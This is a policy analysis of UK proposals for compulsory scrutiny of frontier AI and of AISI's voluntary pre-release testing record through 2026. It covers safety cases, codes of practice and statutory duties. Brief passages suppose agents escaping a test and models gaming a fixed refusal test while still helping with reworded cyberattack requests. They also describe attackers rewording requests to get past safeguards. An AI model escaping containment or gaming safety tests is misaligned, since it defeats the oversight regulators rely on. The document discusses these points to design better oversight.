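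The Commons science committee was more cautious a few months later. It accepted that the sector approach was right, according to WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the approach fell short. It relied on public embarrassment to secure access to models. Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted ministers to say which models AISI had been unable to access, and to name any developer that had refused access despite what it agreed at Bletchley Park. Naming a developer is easy and needs no Act of Parliament, but it works best on a company that cares about its reputation in Britain, and ministers may hesitate to name a company whose cooperation they will soon need.

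The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from a different set of harms, such as discrimination by software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline. Its September 2026 report makes 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence on developers as well as deployers and a ban on emotion inference, the use of software to guess how someone feels (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee also wants its new regulator to cover the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This would catch many harms that a frontier audit would miss, since a crude model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one, but it would also be a far larger job.

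Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill in 2023 and again in 2025. It would create an AI Authority and require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to let accredited independent auditors examine its processes and systems. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one has not passed, but it has kept the subject before Parliament. When Holmes secured a Lords debate in June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the House, "Cross-sectoral regulation will come. The question is simply: when?" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She also said that an American executive order that week had compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review. The order called for a voluntary framework, although the Commerce Department used export controls later that month to make Anthropic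 withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

Outside Parliament, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, proposed a stricter system in *Safe before sale* (2023), borrowing from how the US Food and Drug Administration oversees new medical products. Developers would have to justify approval at each of several stages, and a regulator would examine the evidence directly with help from outside assessors. Calls for permission before release continued in September 2026, when speakers at an event in Parliament asked for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

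| Proposal | Who would face scrutiny | Who would carry it out | When, and against what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026 | Frontier developers | Independent verifiers, with a regulator separate from AISI | During training and internal use, and before release, against official risk thresholds | An order restricting or halting deployment |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Developers and deployers | A new AI regulator | Across the supply chain, against a duty of due diligence | The regulator's enforcement powers |
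| Lords communications committee, 2024 | Developers of high-risk, high-impact models | Regulators, some with new powers to investigate | Mandatory safety tests, using accredited standards | Penalties from those regulators |
| Commons science committee, 2024 | Developers that had agreed to give access | AISI | Before release, with no legal standard | Public naming of any that refused |
| Lord Holmes's Bill | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Auditors with accreditation from a new AI Authority | As ministers' regulations require | Offences and fines that ministers could create |
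| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Developers of general-purpose models | A regulator, with outside assessors | At approval gates, where the developer must prove safety | Refusal of approval |

The proposals differ most in how many organisations they cover. Holmes's Bill could apply to a dentist who uses AI to book appointments, while the business committee's main proposals would affect perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them foreign. The narrower scope makes it much easier to find enough competent auditors.

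### Support from MI6 and from developers

At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers to open their models to independent testing before release because "released models cannot be recalled". Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, also reported her warning that flaws found by AI could cause a period of widespread cyber disruption. Her appeal extended "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", according to Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*.

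Metreweli addressed the companies and did not ask Parliament for a law, so Reynolds could endorse almost everything she said. But her point about recall is the best reason to test models before release. If a model cannot be withdrawn, a regulator that acts only after something goes wrong can no longer order anything useful.

Burnham has moved closer to the committee on substance. On 30 November he put forward four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how well the companies manage risk. He also said that more AI-assisted cyber attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report. However, the Prime Minister's Office presents them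 in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) as a call for nations to act together. Burnham described them as the start of a conversation that Britain would lead through its G20 presidency in 2027, but he did not promise a domestic law.

Some of the companies that would face audits say they want regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic urged British legislators to regulate AI when they appeared before Byrne's committee in October (InternetUA, *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ*, 2026, relaying a report in Wired). They spoke five weeks before the committee published its ten gaps, so they were not endorsing that list. OpenAI was more specific in September, when it asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks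 Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Those proposals overlap heavily with the committee's list. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) had gone further, proposing licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

These statements make it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, since the companies know what the work would involve. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a separate British regime, because a developer may support a single set of American rules partly to avoid answering to dozens of different authorities.

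### Would audits protect the largest companies?

Industry support also invites suspicion, because an established company can benefit from a costly rule that hurts its rivals more. If an audit cost £5 million, a developer that spends billions of pounds a year on computing would barely notice, but a start-up that had raised £20 million would spend a quarter of its money before selling anything. The same concern applies to Microsoft's proposal to license data centres, since Microsoft owns many of them.

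The Lords committee took this danger seriously in 2024. It described a race between open and closed developers, each seeking rules that suited it, and urged the government to guard against regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Onwurah raised a similar concern in her September letter. She objected that Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan, was taking what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She asked what safeguards would protect the agency's independence.

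Supporters of audits answer that their proposals cover only a few companies, which a law can ensure by setting thresholds. California's 2025 frontier AI law reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A British start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would be far below both thresholds, so the first companies to pay would be the large developers that asked for rules.

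This is a good answer for most start-ups, but it fails for Holmes's Bill, which has no such limit. Even under a narrow law, a company about to catch up with the leaders would face its first audit just as it became a serious competitor. Raising the revenue limit would spare that company, but might also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model. Computing is also becoming cheaper, so a fixed training-compute limit would gradually cover more developers unless the regulator revised it.

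Open-weight developers have the strongest complaint. Safeguards on releases that cannot be undone would burden them far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main products are closed models that compete with free downloads. Such releases are still dangerous, for the reason Metreweli gave. Parliament would need to look most carefully at this part of any law, where the interests of closed developers and the public are hardest to tell apart. Requiring the regulator to publish its thresholds and its reasons for them would help, because a smaller developer could then challenge a limit that seemed to protect a competitor more than the public.

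### How Starmer's testing law lapsed

Labour came to power in 2024 intending to write a law of this kind. Peter Kyle, who became Keir Starmer's first technology secretary, said Labour would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI on a statutory footing and "require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. He thought the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

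In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation within a year would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The plan was modest given the committee's ten gaps, since it dealt mainly with access, but it would have settled whether a developer could refuse it.

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and the Guardian reported the next month that British ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with his administration. By June, Kyle wanted to expand it from a short law on a handful of developers into a broader bill that also covered copyright, the subject of a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. The broader bill could not reach Parliament before the next session. Starmer moved Kyle to the business department that September. The new session opened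 in 2026 without a frontier AI bill, and Burnham replaced Starmer in July.

Ministers put off compulsory testing while they waited for Washington and argued about copyright, and nothing in this history shows that they had found it unworkable. In the meantime, AISI continued to get models without a law, which became the main argument against legislating. When Reynolds rejected compulsory testing on 6 December, he also argued that a British law could do only so much because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so ministers have until mid-January 2027 to answer the ten gaps one by one.

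## Designs that combine principles with compulsory scrutiny

A law could state a developer's duty in one sentence and still require the developer to show how it meets that duty. Lord Holmes's Bill would require audits, but he does not oppose principles. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) objects that Britain's five principles are voluntary and that the regulators applying them lack expertise in AI. Parallel Parliament's record of the Lords debate he secured in June includes a call for "principles-based, outcomes-focused" legislation that puts the principles on a statutory footing.

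### When to use a principle and when to use a rule

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), by researchers based mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, makes the most detailed argument for this middle position. It compares a 70-miles-per-hour limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. A driver can check the limit in advance, and a camera can enforce it. The instruction also covers fog and ice, but someone has to judge each case. The paper treats the choice between rules and principles as a matter of degree, and argues that lawmakers should make it separately for each requirement.

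They offer four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be: how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. The answers to the first two support a specific rule about fire doors, because engineers know how fire spreads and that a closed door slows it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which safeguards will still work on next year's AI models.

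Whether a company cares enough about public safety matters less to the choice between principles and rules than it seems, as the paper acknowledges. A company that cares too little may interpret a principle to suit itself, but it may also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In either case, someone has to watch it closely.

Whether Parliament, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail also depends on who has the knowledge, who can revise the text quickly, whose interests are closest to the public's, and whether those who delegate the job can supervise it. A standards body full of developers' employees might know the most about safeguards but prefer the cheapest ones.

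Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed before the Bletchley Park summit. They concluded that rules on what developers must report could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They placed rules on protecting models from theft between specific and broad, because national security specialists understand how spies steal things but AI systems have unfamiliar weaknesses. They concluded that requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay broad. Such testing depends on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or extra training, and a developer's own staff usually know best how to do that with their model.

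The law would apply only to frontier developers, with exact requirements for disclosure and broad duties on safety measures. It might initially require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent specialists examined how they did so. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. The state would build up its own expertise, and detailed rules would replace many of the broad duties as good practice emerged.

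American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had burdened operators without preventing accidents such as Three Mile Island. The paper notes that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, since the military had developed the technology. That distinction is fair, but the history still suggests that a regulator should be able to withdraw a rule as easily as it adds one.

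A duty to keep risk "acceptable" also does not specify who decides what is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide. This is compatible with this approach if ministers set the acceptable level of risk and developers choose the safeguards.

### A statutory duty to prevent harm

The committee thinks five approaches may be necessary, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Britain has a close precedent in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which gave employers broad duties in place of separate rules for factories, mines and offices. Employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

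Under a similar AI law, Parliament would state the duty and the developer would choose its safeguards. An inspector could then demand records, order improvements or stop a dangerous activity, as workplace inspectors can now. If the case went to court, the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, as the accused must under the 1974 Act.

An organisation can breach a safety duty without anyone being hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over a poorly maintained cooling system that could have spread legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to show that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria. On the same reasoning, a developer whose agents escaped from a test could be in breach even if the agents did no damage.

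This would go well beyond the present law of negligence, which mainly compensates people after an injury. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, found no conceptual barrier to applying negligence to harm from AI. But it thought that developers of foundation models, general-purpose models that others build products on, would generally be less exposed to liability than careless users, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A statutory duty could correct this imbalance, consistent with the Joint Committee on Human Rights' view that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

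A chatbot with millions of users will sometimes give harmful advice, so an absolute duty to prevent harm would put every developer permanently in breach and leave the regulator to choose whom to punish. A duty to prevent harm "so far as is reasonably practicable" would avoid that, but developers may have to wait years for a court to decide what the phrase requires.

### Codes of practice under the Online Safety Act

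The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with that uncertainty by attaching codes of practice to broad duties. Online services must assess the risk that people will use them to commit crimes, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom drafts codes that recommend measures, such as making a named senior person accountable for compliance. After consultation, the codes go to ministers and then to Parliament. A company that adopts the relevant measures has met its duty in law. It may use other measures instead, but it must record how they meet the duty.

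The Act also lets Ofcom demand information, enter premises, carry out audits, and appoint an outside expert to examine a company at the company's expense. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A frontier AI law could copy most of this. The broad duty would cover dangers that nobody had foreseen, and the code would give new developers specific steps to follow.

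But codes can take a long time to write. The first codes under the Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025, nearly 17 months after the Act became law in October 2023. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of cyber tasks that AI can finish would grow about tenfold in that time. A code for a dozen frontier developers should be quicker to write than Ofcom's, which covered thousands of very different services, but it would still need frequent revision.

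Developers can also treat a code as the most they need to do. Suppose a developer follows every recommended measure and then discovers a new way to bypass its safeguards. Under the Online Safety Act model, it could argue that it had already complied. Parliament could withhold that protection from a developer that knew of a serious risk the code did not cover. Developers would have slightly less certainty, but the public would not have to wait for the next edition of the code to be protected from such risks.

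### Safety cases offshore and in nuclear power

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation was safe enough. He also recommended removing responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for encouraging oil production. The government accepted both recommendations.

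An operator now has to identify what could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, and show how it controls each danger. Independent specialists check the equipment on which safety depends, including fire pumps and emergency valves. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator has examined and accepted the case. After that, the operator must do what it promised in the case, seek acceptance again before a major change, and review the whole case at least every five years.

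The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches conditions to each nuclear site licence and can require the operator to get its permission before moving from one stage to the next, such as from building a reactor to loading its fuel. Similar hold points could suit frontier AI, because a model may be dangerous before it is on sale. A developer might need an accepted safety case before giving a new model to its own researchers, and a fuller one before giving it to customers.

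Schuett and colleagues suggest safety cases as one way to make broad duties enforceable. The developer proposes safeguards and has to defend them, so the regulator does not have to devise them. But a safety case for AI would rest on less evidence than one for an offshore platform. Engineers have decades of records on how often valves stick and pumps fail, and a platform changes slowly. A developer may have had its new model for only a few months, and a five-year review would come several model generations too late.

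### Hassabis's industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry supply the expertise instead. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. SiliconANGLE explains that FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the brokers and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency.

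Frontier developers would at first share their models voluntarily with the proposed US-led body, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would test the models for dangerous capabilities and cyber risks and try to bypass their safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* says it would cover open and closed models, both American and foreign. Companies would provide most of the computing and technical staff, but independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if testing revealed a major risk.

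The idea gained support quickly. Within days the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, which Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted independent testing and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their positions. By September the three companies were discussing a joint standards body.

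FINRA has authority because American brokers who deal with the public must generally join it, and because a public agency approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A voluntary club of AI developers would have neither advantage. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group, said that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She feared that testing would become a "checkbox exercise" without common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a legal requirement to fix what the testers find.

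A body that relies on the largest developers for its staff and computers may also hesitate to fail their models, adding to the risk of regulatory capture that peers raised in 2024. Compulsory fees and a public supervisor with its own testers would reduce this risk. But all three chief executives want the United States to set the terms, so that supervisor would probably be American. Britain could use the body's results as evidence, but it would still need its own authority if it wanted to disagree with them.

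### Preventing serious help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software. The hospital's security team wants to use the model to repair the flaws, and criminals want to use it to exploit them. Parliament wants developers to prevent their models from giving serious help with cyberattacks, and could write that requirement in any of the following ways. The figures are invented.

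| | Pure principle | Fixed test | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | Reasonable steps to prevent serious help with cyberattacks | Refusal of at least 98 per cent of 500 set requests for help with an attack | Proof before release that the model is safe enough against this misuse |
| What the developer submits | Nothing before release, but its records if the regulator asks | Its score, the full test logs and the version it tested | An argument covering the model's abilities, safeguards, monitoring and protection from theft, with the evidence |
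| What the regulator checks | Whether the steps were reasonable, usually after an attack | Whether the score is genuine and customers will get the same version | Whether the evidence supports each claim, and what the argument leaves out |

A developer can game the principle by not looking for problems. If it never pays skilled hackers to probe the model, it will have no damaging findings on file when the regulator asks. It can also point out that its competitors do no more, even though they can all save money by skipping the same tests. A duty to disclose which tests the company ran, and which it decided against, would make this harder.

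The fixed test gives the developer a reason to train the model on requests like the 500 in the test. The model may then refuse those requests but help with the same attack when someone describes it differently. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and cut emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Keeping the requests secret and changing them often would help, but the regulator would then need people who could write good new ones.

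Even an honest pass may offer little protection. If an attacker rewords a forbidden request 100 times and each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer might block the account after the tenth attempt, but no one can tell from a refusal score whether it would. A stricter pass mark could also lead the model to refuse requests from the hospital's own security team.

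In its safety case, the developer might show what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, how long outside specialists needed to get past them, and how soon its staff would notice a suspicious customer. The regulator could ask AISI to repeat the most important tests. It might then accept the case on condition that only verified security teams can use the model's most powerful functions.

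A clever developer could game its safety case by choosing convenient assumptions, such as an amateur attacker working alone when the real danger is an organised gang, or by burying an unfavourable result deep in a long document. The RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. They had left around 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had not stopped them.

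The safety case is still the best of the three for this requirement, because the developer has to set out its reasoning in a form that a competent critic can challenge. The fixed test is useful as a minimum requirement within the case. The regulator should also be able to see every relevant test result, including those the developer chose to leave out, and a senior executive should be personally answerable for ensuring that the case is presented honestly.

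### Could the regulator judge the developers' evidence?

These designs depend on the skill of the people who scrutinise developers' arguments. The main objection to broad duties is that a regulator can enforce them well only if it is as expert as the companies. A junior official can compare a score with a pass mark, but finding an unstated assumption in a 700-page argument takes someone who could have written it. Developers can pay such people far more than the civil service can.

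Schuett and colleagues reply that judging a safety measure is much easier than specifying one, and that a regulator can hire independent experts where it lacks its own. Their reply is only partly convincing. A reader can spot a weak argument without being able to write a better one, but it is much harder to notice a danger that the developer never mentioned, and the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser may miss it too.

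More practically, Britain already has AISI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister's claim that AISI had engaged with every frontier company before it deployed its models. "Engaged" could mean less than full access, but few other governments have staff with comparable experience. The number of cases also looks manageable. If a dozen developers each submitted four cases a year, and each case occupied four specialists for six weeks, the work would take about 26 full-time people, or roughly a quarter of AISI's technical specialists. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and releases tend to come in clusters, but a government could handle this with more recruitment and funding.

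AISI's specialists know how to test models and safeguards, but a safety-case regulator would also need investigators who could establish whether managers had ignored a warning, security inspectors who could check who was able to copy the model, and lawyers who could defend a refusal in court. The nuclear and offshore regulators have people with some of these skills and could lend staff while a new body trained its own.

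Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the committee wants, also helps. The regulator can ask for better evidence when it does not understand a claim, and the developer bears the consequences of the delay. Ministers could still undermine this by pressing for quick approval. Cullen wanted offshore safety kept apart from the department that promoted oil to prevent similar pressure.

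## Whether voluntary access gives the government what it needs

A regulator needs access to a developer's evidence to judge it, and AISI has always relied on developers to grant that access voluntarily. Ministers say this works. AISI has tested more than 30 models without a law requiring access, and ministers fear that such a law would put its existing access at risk. Critics point to Anthropic's release of one of its most powerful models in September 2026, before AISI had seen it.

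### The pledges at Bletchley Park and Seoul

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The underlying document was a session chair's statement rather than a contract. It set out a shared plan for testing but did not oblige any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, nevertheless said developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute, and WiredGov published his committee's view that a refusal would contravene the agreement. That was a reasonable reading of Sunak's announcement, but the summit statement gave the committee little basis for demanding access from a reluctant developer.

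In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess the risks of its models before release, to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The promise on outside testing was much weaker. Companies would take account, "as appropriate", of evaluations by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments chose. A footnote defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta this is the United States, so Britain had no particular claim under the commitments to see their models.

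Britain has since signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These mostly cover the use of AI in public services and the wider economy, with a passage on continued work with AISI. They create no legal obligations, so a developer that stops cooperating may displease ministers but does not break a contract.

### What AISI receives and who learns the results

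The most detailed public account of AISI's access dates from October 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their joint work on safeguards with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that the companies provided models, documentation, unreleased tools, and details of their safeguards. OpenAI also let AISI use "helpful-only" versions of its models, which do not refuse dangerous requests, and read the reasoning of the automated monitor that watches for misuse.

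AISI can learn much more than an ordinary customer, who gets neither a helpful-only version of the model nor the monitor's reasoning. With the helpful-only version, AISI can test whether the model knows how to do something dangerous separately from whether the safeguards stop it from helping. By reading the monitor's reasoning, AISI can see why an attack got through, while a customer could only guess and try again.

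The memoranda set no minimum period for testing. When AISI and its American counterpart published their results on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they warned that their time and resources had been limited and that longer testing might have changed their conclusions. The developer also needs time to act on the results. If AISI finds a serious weakness five days before a launch, the developer may be able to block one form of attack but is very unlikely to redesign the safeguard.

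AISI gives its findings to the developer and shares what it learns within government. In a February 2024 explanation of its approach, it said it would publish only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep details of its methods secret so that nobody could prepare a model for the tests. It did not aim to declare any model safe, and it left responsibility for release decisions with the developers. If AISI objects to a release, therefore, it can argue with the developer and alert ministers, who can also try to persuade the developer, but the developer makes the final decision.

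The government has not published the terms for individual tests. Outsiders do not know how many days AISI normally gets to test a model, whether a developer can refuse a particular kind of access, whether the developer may review or veto what AISI publishes, or whether the developer must report back on what it fixed. A standard agreement covering these points would reveal nothing about any model, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it.

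### The access record from 2024 to 2026

The arrangement started badly. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute access, and that Anthropic had done the same with its latest models in March. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to answering to every country separately and said "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The Commons science committee took up these reports in May, according to Computer Weekly. Access then improved quickly, and Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June.

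| Date | Model | AISI's access | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | New models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | None before release, at the time of the report | Politico, mostly from unnamed sources |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release | Anthropic's announcement |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Before release | Joint report with AISI's American counterpart |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late: only after release | Google's reply to Time magazine |
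| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Before release, including helpful-only versions | Accounts by OpenAI and AISI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 | Before release | An MP's written question |
| Late 2025 | Latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta | Undisclosed | Ministers declined to answer |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos and Claude Fable | Before release | A minister in the Lords |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | Financial Times, then AISI's director |
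| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Tested in the week of release | Press reports |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Under test on 12 October | Narayan's statement to Parliament |

In August 2025, some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The pledge's wording gives both sides some support, since a company that need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" can do much of its outside testing late.

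The public record for late 2025 is incomplete because the government chose not to say which other companies had given AISI early access. An MP noted that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. Ministers have been more open when the news was good. Westminster Brief reports that one told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment, and that another told the Lords in June that AISI had been among only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable. If ministers can confirm access to those models, it is hard to see what harm a yes or no about Meta would have done.

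### Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved organisations in the United States. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the model had relaxed safeguards and that Anthropic had not given it to AISI. Relaxed safeguards make sense for security specialists, who may need a working attack to check that a repair holds, but they also give AISI particular reason to examine the model.

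The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed AISI, which is true only if one leaves out the models it released in March 2024.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why AISI had to wait. It announced that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners, as quickly as possible. Anthropic had good reason to be careful after the June export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered even foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries.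 The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

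Anthropic therefore probably held the model back because Washington wanted it to. This is an inference, because the published accounts do not establish that the request came before 1 September. The official's claim about every new model also needs explaining, since AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before the launch. If so, the policy might have been in place for months without preventing AISI from testing any model before launch, until a developer released one before AISI's turn.

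In the first official response, the Cabinet Office told journalists that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, but did not say whether AISI had seen the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's decision caused private concern in Whitehall and at AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some in Britain feared the US government would be the only one reviewing frontier models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter later that month.

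Parliament and ministers then took it up separately. On 22 September Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the four main American developers to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, starting with whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing. De Zoete appeared before the committee on 13 October. Meanwhile, ministers lobbied the companies and the American government, first at the King's gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland and then at the United Nations in New York.

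On 12 October, the day before the hearing, Narayan announced that Britain had retained early access. The press reported this as an American U-turn, but his evidence for it was incomplete. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the White House request that Politico described had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He also did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), he told Bloomberg he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

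The latest official account is no more specific. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 3 December that AISI had a strong relationship with Anthropic and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). He did not say whether AISI had seen the paused model.

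If AISI does not get early access to a model, it can still test the public version the day after the model goes on general sale. It could not do that with Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was not offering the model to foreign organisations. That restriction also meant that few people in Britain could misuse the model, but criminals might still steal it or hijack an approved customer's account. A British hospital preparing for that would want to know what the model could do.

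### How complete is the access?

In October 2025 Narayan said AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023, or about one every three weeks, in a written answer that Parallel Parliament published. This headline figure is hard to interpret because it combines tests before release with tests after release, which need much less cooperation. Ministers repeated the figure in January 2026, in the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and in April, in another written answer that Parallel Parliament published. It was probably out of date by then, since AISI had presumably continued testing.

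Ministers also have not said how many frontier models developers released over the same period. AISI saw nearly all of them if there were 35, but missed most if there were 100. The total depends partly on whether every minor update counts as a model, which is a reason for the government to publish a list so that others can do their own count.

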